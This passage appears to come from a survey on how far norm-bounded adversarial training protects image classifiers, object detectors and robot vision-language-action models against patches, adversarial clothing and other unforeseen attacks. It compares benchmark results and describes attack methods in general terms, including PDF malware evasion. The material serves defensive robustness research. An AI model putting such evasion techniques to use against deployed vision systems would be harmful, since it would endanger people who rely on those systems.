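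If a model withstands the norm-bounded attack on 50 of 100 images, the patch attack on 40, and both on 30, its robust accuracy on the union is 30%, which is 20 percentage points lower than on the norm-bounded attack alone. Dai and colleagues tested their networks in this way. Their CIFAR-10 network with 47.5% accuracy on its source attack stayed at 47.5% when the attacker could also recolour images, but fell to 4.4% when the added attack instead bent the image slightly.

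Someone worried about stickers also needs the accuracy against patches alone, which is 40% in the example. An ordinary model may fail on every image under the norm-bounded attack and so score zero on the union, even if it handles patches well.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a public comparison of defences against several attacks, classifies these situations by what the developer knows. The developer has "no knowledge" if the attacker uses only patches and the developer has prepared only for ℓp perturbations. The developer has "partial knowledge" if the attacker can use the known attacks as well as others, and this category includes unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge more realistic for image classification, since known attacks remain available to an attacker. That is reasonable if the attacker can upload a file. But a person with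 a sticker and no access to the camera's output can't use the known digital attacks, so "no knowledge" describes that attacker better.

Robustness to a union of attack types does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers in their artificial task, combining a weakened ℓ∞ perturbation with a weakened rotation or shift can do more damage than choosing freely between the two at full strength. A physical attacker can likewise put a sticker on a sign and tilt it.

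Other researchers use "unforeseen" more loosely. A later revision of the 2019 paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, defines an attack as unforeseen if the developer did not use it in preparing the defence, however much its changes overlap with those used in training. This definition suits stickers, but it can make a defence look more general than it is. Dai and colleagues give the example of a 2021 method that trains on a broad set of changes, limited by a measure of visual similarity. Its inventors tested it on attacks that were not explicitly used in training, but the broad set already contained a large portion of them.

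### What a fair test needs

A test of transfer needs to compare the norm-trained model with both an undefended model of the same design and a model trained on the attack itself. Suppose the norm-trained model keeps 40% accuracy under a patch attack. If the undefended model keeps 38% and the patch-trained model keeps 80%, norm-bounded training has achieved almost nothing. If those figures are 5% and 45%, it has achieved nearly as much as training on patches.

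Comparing the defended model with an undefended one shows the effect of adversarial training. The two models should have the same architecture and training images. The experimenter should also report clean accuracy for both, because a defended model with 60% clean accuracy can't have more than 60% robust accuracy, however little the patch affects it.

The model trained on the target attack shows how much protection was possible. In the follow-up study by Kang and colleagues, the best such models kept 64.7% accuracy against the strongest simulated fog but 22.5% against the strongest elastic attack, which warps the image. A model that keeps 20% is therefore close to the best known result against warping and far from it against fog. Kang and colleagues build this comparison into a score:

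UAR(A) = 100 × [ Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) ] / [ Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ) ]

Acc is the tested model's accuracy under attack A at strength εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy that training on A achieved at the same strength. Both sums run over six strengths. With only three, a model that keeps 80%, 60% and 10% accuracy where the best models trained on A keep 84%, 75% and 41% would score 100 × 150/200 = 75. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains that a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. Such a model may still be unsafe, because the models trained on A may themselves do badly.

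The attack must also be adaptive, meaning designed against the defended model, because a patch computed on the undefended model would mostly test whether the attack transfers between models. Kaufmann and colleagues give their attackers full access to the model and require every defence to let them compute gradients.

Tests of transfer are particularly likely to overstate robustness when a network's training hides useful gradients from the attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and it appeared to resist all three. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to resist ℓ∞ perturbations in a way that hid useful gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so the gradient-based tests overstated its protection against those two. A careful test therefore includes at least one attack that doesn't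 use gradients, and runs attacks for many steps. Kang and colleagues used 200 steps in their follow-up tests, compared with 10 in most of the training.

The last requirement is to test transfer at a range of attack strengths. An elastic attack gives each pixel the colour of a nearby point, moving neighbouring pixels together so that the picture bends smoothly. It can change pixel values greatly without adding any pattern, since a one-pixel shift at a sharp black-and-white edge takes some values from 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues trained a network against ℓ2 perturbations up to a length of about 37.6, then attacked it with elastic distortions of increasing size. The network seemed to defend well against small distortions, but the protection disappeared at large sizes. Testing only small distortions would therefore have suggested that robustness had transferred from ℓ2 to elastic attacks.

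Part of the success against small distortions means little, because very weak attacks are easy to resist. At the smallest elastic setting, the best model trained on elastic attacks kept 85.9% accuracy, close to the 86.7% an ordinary model reached on clean images. But leaving out weak attacks leads to underestimating how much robustness transfers. In their earlier study, Kang and colleagues deliberately removed the small elastic distortions from their results, and training on other attacks then seemed to give almost no robustness to elastic attacks. The full results, which covered both weak and strong attacks, showed that robustness had transferred up to a certain strength.

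They recommend starting the range where a model trained on the attack does about as well as an ordinary model on clean images. It should end where the attack substantially reduces even a trained model's accuracy, or where the images begin to confuse people. Another reason to set the range with strong models, according to OpenAI, is that an attack allowed a large distortion uses all of it only when the defence is strong. Against an undefended model, the altered image may look almost untouched, which gives a false idea of how much the attack can distort an image.

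A patch's strength depends mainly on its area, because its pixels can already take any value. The experimenter should test several sizes, since a small sticker alone could make norm-bounded training look effective and a very large one alone could make every defence look useless. The strength of the training should also vary, because it can determine whether the training helps or harms. In an example from OpenAI, training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations at first improved accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but beyond a certain point accuracy against ℓ1 fell while accuracy against ℓ∞ stayed about the same.

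## Does norm-bounded training protect against physical attacks?

The direct evidence comes from simulated attacks, in which software adds stickers, glasses or clothing to an image. It therefore shows only whether robustness to norm-bounded perturbations transfers to these edited images. The results vary widely, as norm-bounded training raised one object detector's AP50 under attack from 0.3 to 39.6 but lowered another's from 53.9 to 29.9.

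### Glasses and stop signs

In 2019, Wu and colleagues ran what they call the first investigation of this question for deep neural networks in computer vision. They simulated two attacks that had already worked on real objects: the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues and the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They optimised both against the model under test and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

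They tested two defences. The first was PGD training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 or 8 on the 0–255 scale. Training directly at a limit of 16 made no progress. They also tried a curriculum that starts at a limit of 4 and doubles it in stages up to 32. The second defence was randomized smoothing, which includes training the network on noisy images.

The face network recognised ten people, with 300 to 500 photographs of each, and was 98.9% accurate on clean test photographs. The best norm-trained model, with a limit of 8, had a clean accuracy below 70% and an accuracy below 40% against strong versions of the attack. The curriculum models kept much higher clean accuracy but were far less robust to the glasses, even after training at a limit of 32. The smoothed models' accuracy fell below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

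The test set for the stickers was 40 images of stop signs, all of which the undefended network classified correctly before the attack. The next table shows how the best variant of each defence performs as the attacker takes more optimisation steps.

| Model | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Norm-trained, curriculum up to 16 | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
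| Randomized smoothing | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Against the strongest attack, the norm-trained network classified 17 signs correctly, compared with 10 for the undefended network. This is weak evidence that norm-bounded training helps, particularly since most of the other norm-trained variants were at best slightly better than the undefended network. Smoothing did better on the signs, although its results varied so much between runs that Wu and colleagues averaged five of them. Smoothing had almost no effect against the glasses.

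### Was the training itself at fault?

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for these poor results. Norm-bounded attacks may be so hard to train against that the models never became robust to anything. Or the models may have become robust to norm-bounded attacks, but those attacks may be too different from glasses and stickers for the robustness to transfer.

They attacked the curriculum models with the kind of perturbation used in their training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, the undefended face network scored 0%, while the network trained up to a limit of 16 scored 73.6%. For traffic signs of all kinds, the figures were 24.7% and 86.8%. Smoothed models also held up well against ℓ2 attacks, the type smoothing is best suited to. The training had worked against these attacks, so they concluded that the norm-bounded attack model is a poor match for physical attacks.

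This control shows that the models had learned something, but it doesn't separate the effect of an attack's shape from that of its strength. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 224-by-224 colour image contain about 9,800 pixel values. Changing each by half its range gives an ℓ2 norm of about 49, four times the largest that an ℓ∞ limit of 8 allows. The norm-trained models may therefore have failed partly because the glasses were a much stronger attack. At a limit of 16, the same face network kept only 36.0% accuracy even against PGD.

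However, networks that Wu and colleagues trained on pasted rectangles withstood the glasses far better, so some training can resist them. That comparison supports their conclusion more directly than the control does. The control also covers only the curriculum models, but the model that did best against the glasses was trained at a fixed limit of 8.

### The effect of patch size

Wu and colleagues also tested universal patches, like Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, at random positions on faces and traffic signs. They designed each patch to produce one particular wrong label. The next table gives accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers. The norm-trained rows are for the curriculum up to a limit of 16, and both smoothed rows use the same amount of noise.

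| Images and model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, undefended | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces, norm-trained | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Faces, smoothed | 97.7% | 81.1% | 58.8% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| Signs, undefended | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs, norm-trained | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
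| Signs, smoothed | 95.4% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

On traffic signs, norm-bounded training raised accuracy under attack by 11 to 25 percentage points at every patch size. On faces, it lowered accuracy when the patch was small. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the norm-trained network was 32 points less accurate than the undefended one, compared with 5 points less accurate on clean photographs. It did better than the undefended network only when the patch covered 15% or more of the image, and at those sizes both networks were wrong most of the time.

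The harm may have the same cause as the conflict in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, since a small patch can hide or imitate one of the few strong features that a norm-trained network relies on. For example, a network that recognises a face mainly by the eyes would do much worse if a patch covered them. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the benefit on traffic signs.

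The training details also mattered. On traffic signs, a network trained at a fixed limit of 8 gained only 1 to 6 points over the undefended network, much less than the curriculum model. Someone who tested only that network would have concluded that norm-bounded training was nearly useless against patches.

### Hiding people from detectors

Li and colleagues found larger benefits in object detectors. Their main norm-trained detector came from AdvOD, a method that some of them had developed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations but had not yet tested on physical attacks. They also trained their own detector with PBCAT, which uses a mixture of patches and faint noise, and compared it with the norm-trained and undefended detectors.

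The detectors learned to find 80 kinds of everyday object, and the main tests measured how well they found people under three adaptive attacks. AdvPatch puts a printed-style patch on each person. AdvTexture is Hu and colleagues' repeating clothing pattern, and AdvCaT is a later clothing pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, software rendered a 3D person in the patterned outfit and placed it in 130 background scenes.

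The tests covered three detectors with different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. FCOS predicts labels and boxes across the image in a single stage. DN-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network in which information from any part of the image can affect the prediction for any other part. The scores are AP50.

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
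|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, norm-trained | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS, undefended | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, norm-trained | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR, undefended | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, norm-trained | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On Faster R-CNN, norm-bounded training helped against all three attacks and barely affected clean performance, which fell from 96.2 to 95.9 on the photographs used for AdvPatch. It helped against the clothing attacks even though the training had included nothing like them. Li and colleagues also tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of them designed to find, mask or suppress patches. None scored above 6.0 against either clothing attack, but two beat the norm-trained detector against AdvPatch, one slightly (57.1) and one clearly (64.4).

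Another attack put a small patch on every object in general photographs, covering 1% to 5% of the object's bounding box. Norm-bounded training raised the scores of all three detectors, from about 18 to 31 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.6 to 26.7 for FCOS and from 7.3 to 32.0 for DN-DETR.

FCOS is harder to explain, because its score under AdvPatch fell by 24 points. Some of that drop could come from lower clean performance, which Li and colleagues don't report for FCOS or DN-DETR. AdvPatch may also have produced a weak patch against the undefended FCOS, in which case the score of 53.9 overstates that model's robustness. The small-patch attack gives this second explanation some support, since it reduced the undefended FCOS to almost the same score as the undefended Faster R-CNN. But the two attacks used different images and methods, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

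### Why the results vary

A rough calculation shows why training against faint noise might give some protection against patches, and why the protection might fail. If an attacker changes each pixel value i by a small amount δᵢ, the loss rises by approximately

Σ over i of gᵢ · δᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. An attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ limit ε on every value, as FGSM does, raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A patch attacker who changes values by 0.5 raises it by about 0.5 times the sum of the |gᵢ| inside the patch.

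If every gradient in a 224-by-224 image has the same size g, a faint attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 raises the loss by about 4,722g, and a 50-by-50-pixel patch raises it by 3,750g. Norm-bounded training makes the gradients smaller, so it should weaken both attacks by a similar proportion.

The protection becomes less reliable if the gradients are uneven. If they are three times the average in one spot, a patch placed there raises the loss by 11,250g, while the faint attack still raises it by only 4,722g. Training against faint noise reduces the total over the whole image but can leave a few sensitive spots, which a patch attacker can look for. The approximation also fails for large changes, and a patch can move pixel values into a range where the training did not keep the loss low. None of these experiments measured the gradients, so the calculation is only a plausible explanation for the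 mixed results.

How a detector's backbone was pretrained seems to matter too. The backbone is the part of the network that turns the image into features, and developers usually train it first as an image classifier. AdvOD starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also tested MTD, an older norm-bounded method, without such a backbone.

| Faster R-CNN, norm-trained | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
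|---|---|---|---|
| MTD, ordinary backbone | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD, adversarially trained backbone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

The two detectors scored almost the same against the patch and fairly close against the camouflage, but only the one with the adversarially trained backbone had any real protection from AdvTexture. Li and colleagues say that detectors need such a backbone for adversarial training to succeed. Their table fits that view, but AdvOD and MTD are different methods, so the backbone may not be the only cause of the gap. The backbone is also not enough by itself, because DN-DETR trained with AdvOD had no protection from either kind of clothing.

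The norm-trained Faster R-CNN resisted AdvCaT better than AdvTexture, possibly because AdvCaT's pattern has to look like camouflage, which gives its designer less freedom. On FCOS, however, the norm-trained detector did better against AdvTexture, scoring 30.1 compared with 17.7 against AdvCaT. The DN-DETR results are also hard to explain by the attack alone. PBCAT reached 56.8 against AdvCaT on DN-DETR, so that detector's design can support robustness to camouflage, but norm-bounded training did not produce it.

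### Ready-made patches on ImageNet classifiers

Attacking each model separately takes a lot of computation, so few studies compare many models. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation by testing every model on the same set of attacked images. They optimised ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each for a different target label, to fool three older classifiers at once. They then pasted the patches onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random shifts and rotations, and tested 127 models on the resulting 50,000 images.

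In their detailed comparison, adding the patches lowered the accuracy of three norm-trained classifiers by 13.0 to 15.5 percentage points. Three ordinary classifiers that were not used to design the patches lost 19.6 to 28.4 points. The patches made the norm-trained models predict the target label at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the ordinary ones. When a patch fooled a norm-trained model, the model nearly always predicted a wrong label other than the target.

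The norm-trained models lost less accuracy to the patches, but they weren't more accurate under attack because they started lower. With the patches added, they scored between 38.5% and 49.5%, while the ordinary models scored between 41.2% and 54.1%. A model trained on far more images, without adversarial training, lost only 6.4 points and kept 77.4% accuracy. For withstanding these patches, extra data would have been more useful than norm-bounded training.

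The experiment provides little evidence about attackers who know the model. All the patches were transferred attacks, which Pintor and colleagues acknowledge give only an approximate measure of robustness. Norm-trained networks tend to rely on different features than the classifiers used to design the patches, so the patches may have transferred badly. The norm-trained models also all used the ResNet-50 architecture, which none of the three ordinary models used, so architecture could explain some of the difference. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the training helps against patches, but less clearly than against the perturbations it was made for.

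### A more favourable case in malware detection

Researchers asked a similar question about malicious software before anyone tested it on stickers. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied programs that detect malicious PDF files. Such a detector turns a file into a list of features, such as whether it contains a certain kind of object, and classifies the list. The simplest way to simulate an attacker is to change the features directly and penalise large changes, but a real attacker has to change the file itself and keep it working as malware.

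Their simulated attacker looks for the feature list x that minimises

f(x) + λ · Σ over i of (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

Here f is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look malicious, x_M is the original malicious file's list of features, and λ sets the penalty for changes. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector on the results of this search until they found no new successful attacks or reached a fixed number of rounds. They then tested each detector with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files and runs each file in a sealed environment to check that it still does harm. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade detection.

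| Detector | Original | Trained on simulated feature changes | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, uses file structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, uses file structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, uses file content | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that norm-based methods can succeed against real attacks. The results for PDFRate support this, since training on the simulated attack worked slightly better than training on the real one. For the two detectors that use file structure, norm-based training gave a large but incomplete benefit. Another version of PDFRate, which records only whether each feature is present, resisted EvadeML every time without any adversarial training. A detector's representation of files can therefore matter as much as its training.

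Tong and colleagues found that the simulated attacker had been changing features that malware needs, such as the object that launches a malicious script. They identified a few of these "conserved features" (eight out of about 6,000 for SL2013) and prevented the simulated attacker from changing them. Robustness to EvadeML then rose to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost.

Most of the detectors trained on the real attack, EvadeML, failed every time when Tong and colleagues tested them against MalGAN, a different attack that only adds features. The detectors trained on simulated changes with conserved features resisted MalGAN every time. Training on an abstract attack can therefore prepare a model for a wider range of real attacks than training on a single realistic one, provided the abstract attack covers the changes that real attackers make.

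Norm-bounded training on images often doesn't meet that condition. In SL2013 and Hidost, each feature is either 0 or 1, so the sum of squares in the formula counts the features changed. With λ at 0.005, the simulated attacker gains by switching any feature that lowers the detector's score by more than 0.005. It can therefore change a few features completely, much as a sticker changes a few pixels. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out such changes. The malware results are good evidence that training on an abstract attack can protect against real ones, but weak evidence that training on faint noise will do the same for images.

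### Vision-language models and robots

Many current systems use an image network as one part of a larger model. In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, a network called a vision encoder converts the picture into a form the language model can use. Developers can apply norm-bounded training to the encoder without changing the rest of the system.

Recent work measures the benefit of this training under ℓ∞ attacks. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), LLaVA with its original encoder fails almost completely at a limit of 8/255, while versions with norm-trained encoders still caption images and answer questions with some success. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several norm-trained encoders at 4/255 and 8/255. As with the face and traffic-sign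 networks, good scores against these attacks don't show that the training protects against stickers.

Robotics researchers now commonly study patch attacks. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, placed a patch covering 5% of the image in simulated household and tabletop tasks. The patch made OpenVLA, a publicly available model of this type, fail every time. It made a stronger model, π0, fail in 48.8% to 80.2% of attempts, depending on the set of tasks. A random patch also made both models fail more often, so part of the damage came from blocking the camera's view or adding a visual distraction.

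Both defences that Zhang and colleagues compare train the vision encoder to cope with patches, as does the defence in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Comparing these defences with an undefended model does not show what norm-bounded training would have achieved. A direct test would put an encoder that has had norm-bounded training into a model like OpenVLA, adapt the rest of the model to it, and then optimise a patch against the whole system.

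Such an encoder may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that their patch draws the model's attention away from the robot's gripper and the object it should pick up. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that the encoder's output at another patch resembles its output for the robot itself, as if a second robot had appeared in the picture. Norm-bounded training teaches an encoder to ignore faint noise, which may not help against a conspicuous false object. But by the same argument, it should not have helped Faster R-CNN against printed clothing, and it did, so the question can only be settled by measurement.

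### Partial and unreliable protection

The detector results are the best evidence that norm-bounded training gives some protection against physical attacks, because the attacker knew each model and the undefended scores were often close to zero. The training raised the score in nine of the twelve combinations of detector and attack. On Faster R-CNN, its AP50 was between half and three-quarters of PBCAT's against the patch and the two clothing attacks. A better attack might reduce these gains, but an improvement from 0.3 to 39.6 is unlikely to be noise.

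Even so, the norm-trained Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people fell from 92.5 without an attack to 30.5 under AdvTexture, a patterned-clothing attack. Developers can't predict from these studies whether a new model will improve as Faster R-CNN did, stay near zero as DN-DETR did against clothing, or become easier to fool as the face network did with small patches. At most, the evidence shows that norm-bounded training often gives partial protection against simulated physical attacks, and that developers can't rely on it without testing their particular model against the particular attack.

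## Does a model have to see similar examples in training?

Norm-bounded training often gave little protection against glasses, small patches and printed clothing. The simplest explanation is that the models had never seen anything like them. Stated generally, this is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a model on an attack makes it robust to that attack.
2. The less a new attack resembles the training attack, the less robust the model is to it.
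3. Physical attacks don't resemble norm-bounded perturbations.
4. Therefore a model must see examples that resemble physical attacks in training before it can withstand them.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If robustness fades gradually as attacks become less alike, a norm-trained model may still be somewhat robust to a sticker. Developers may also be able to make a model more robust without adversarial examples, for instance by training it on more images. Digital attacks are convenient for testing the claims about training and resemblance because software can produce many kinds of attack at any strength.

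### Robustness to the training attack

Training on an attack usually protects against it. Mądry and colleagues showed this for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, and the same holds for other kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. Under this attack, a network with ordinary training had 5.9% accuracy, while one trained on these rotations and shifts had about 83%.

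Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining attacks does extra damage to linear classifiers, and they found the same effect in a neural network. The network, which they trained on both ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations with shifts, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker used whichever of the two worked better on each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### ImageNet-UA

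In their follow-up study, Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. They trained 48 networks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, using eight kinds of attack at different strengths. Three of the attacks change pixels within a limit set by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. The elastic attack warps the image, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store it. Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor covers the image with a striped noise texture.

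In the last four attacks, the attacker optimises the pattern against the model, which is much more damaging than adding the same effect at random. Optimised snowflakes caused more errors than heavy random snow, even though they became fainter during optimisation.

The benchmark's score builds on UAR, which is near 100 when a model does about as well as one trained on the attack. Kang and colleagues leave out ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the attacks developers normally train on, and average the other six:

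mUAR = ⅙ [ UAR(ℓ1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor) ]

For example, a model with scores of 70, 50, 60, 10, 40 and 30 on these attacks would have an mUAR of 43.3. The next table gives some of the results, with ℓ∞ limits on the 0–255 scale and ℓ2 limits for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score on unforeseen attacks |
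|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, limit 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

As the ℓ∞ training limit rose from 4 to 32, the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean score on unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have thought the stronger training was making the model safer.

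Every norm-trained network in the table scored higher against the attack it was trained on than against the unforeseen ones, as the similarity argument predicts. Part of that gap comes from how the score is defined, since a network trained on an attack at a suitable strength will score near 100 against it. But even the network trained at a limit of 32 had more than twice the ordinary network's mean score, so training on faint noise gave some protection against attacks that look nothing like it.

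Similarity to training examples doesn't explain why training against stronger attacks lowered the mean score. Kang and colleagues drew the attack strength for each batch of images at random between zero and the limit, so the network trained with a limit of 32 still saw faint perturbations, though fewer of them. Raising the limit adds stronger examples without making fog or snow less similar to the closest ones. If only the closest examples mattered, the score should have stayed level or risen.

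Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain much of the fall either. The network trained at an ℓ2 limit of 18.8 was less accurate on clean images than the one trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 32, but its mean score was higher (50.5 compared with 31.8). Kang and colleagues suggest that strong ℓ∞ training fits the model to ℓ∞ perturbations at the expense of everything else.

Training on both norms at once took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. In their earlier study, Kang and colleagues found that networks trained on strong elastic warping became more accurate against strong warping but less accurate against every other kind of attack.

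Some methods improved the mean score without training on adversarial examples. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each training image, raised it from 13.2 to 23.2 for a ResNet-50 network. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised it from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither score is close to that of ℓ2 training.

### The enlarged benchmark

The later version of ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, has 19 attacks and uses eight of them for its main score. Four of the eight are new. Wood draws rings over the picture, and Glitch cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over it, and Pixel makes parts of it blocky. The score, UA2, is the model's average accuracy under the eight attacks:

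UA2 = ⅛ Σ over A of Acc(A, ε_A)

Here ε_A is a medium strength for attack A. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that the pictures still showed the same thing. The next table compares four ResNet-50 networks on the full thousand-class ImageNet. CutMix is an ordinary training technique that pastes a piece of one training picture into another.

| Attack | Ordinary | CutMix | ℓ∞-trained, 8/255 | ℓ2-trained, limit 5 |
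|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean (UA2) | 1.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Norm-bounded training again gave partial protection. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but in this comparison its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2%.

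The gains from ℓ∞ training don't clearly track how closely an attack resembles the training examples. ℓ∞ training raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points against the rings of the Wood attack but by only 6.9 points against the JPEG attack. The JPEG attack would be expected to be the closest of the eight to faint pixel noise, because it also has an ℓ∞ limit, though on the numbers in the compressed file. The strength of the JPEG attack doesn't fully explain the small gain, since the ℓ2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy against it.

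Kaleidoscope, which covers parts of the picture with solid shapes, is the closest of these attacks to a sticker, and norm-bounded training gave almost no protection against it. Two larger norm-trained models did slightly better, at 2.5% and 8.1%. DINOv2, a large model trained without adversarial examples, kept 46.2%. It differs from the others in design, size and training images, so we can't tell which of these made the difference, but its result shows that a model can withstand such an attack without having trained on it.

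### When attack types conflict

Training on one attack can even weaken a model against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations in an artificial task, and they proved a similar conflict between ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations or shifts.

The task's one strong feature and many weak ones can be laid out on a grid, like pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong one. A small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N places, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features around it. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring all N places, but it then depends on the weak features that the ℓ∞ attacker controls. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49. As N grows, the lowest possible error, averaged over the two attacks, approaches 50%, the same as random guessing.

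In the CIFAR-10 experiments, how well protection carried over from one attack type to another depended on which type the network was trained on. The network trained on ℓ1 perturbations kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but the one trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept only about 19% against ℓ1 attacks. The network trained on rotations and shifts kept 0% against ℓ∞ attacks, no better than an ordinary network. The ℓ∞-trained network kept about 9% against rotations and shifts, slightly above the ordinary network's 5.9%. These figures depend on the limits chosen for each attack, so a weaker ℓ1 attack would have brought the first two results closer together.

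Conflicts between norms are still a research problem. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalist++* that ℓ∞ training typically weakens robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They train a separate copy of the network for each norm and periodically average the copies' parameters.

Training a model against many attacks at once doesn't always make it less robust to each one. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested 24 image transformations, such as rotation, blur, brightness and fog, which they call physical but apply in software. For each attack, they tried 50 random settings of a transformation and kept the one that harmed the model most. These attacks lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 68.4% to an average of 21.4%. Training a network with one randomly chosen transformation per image raised the average to 50.0% without lowering clean accuracy. The network's robustness to each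 transformation was almost the same as that of a network trained on that transformation alone.

The weakness of the attacks may explain the lack of conflict. An attacker who can choose only an angle or a level of blur has far less control than one who can set each of 150,528 pixel values, so a model may not have to give up useful features to resist the weaker attacker.

### From one strength to another

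A change in attack strength can matter even when the kind of attack stays the same. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate network at each of several ℓ∞ limits and tested each network with PGD at all of those limits. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18.

| Training limit | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
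|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
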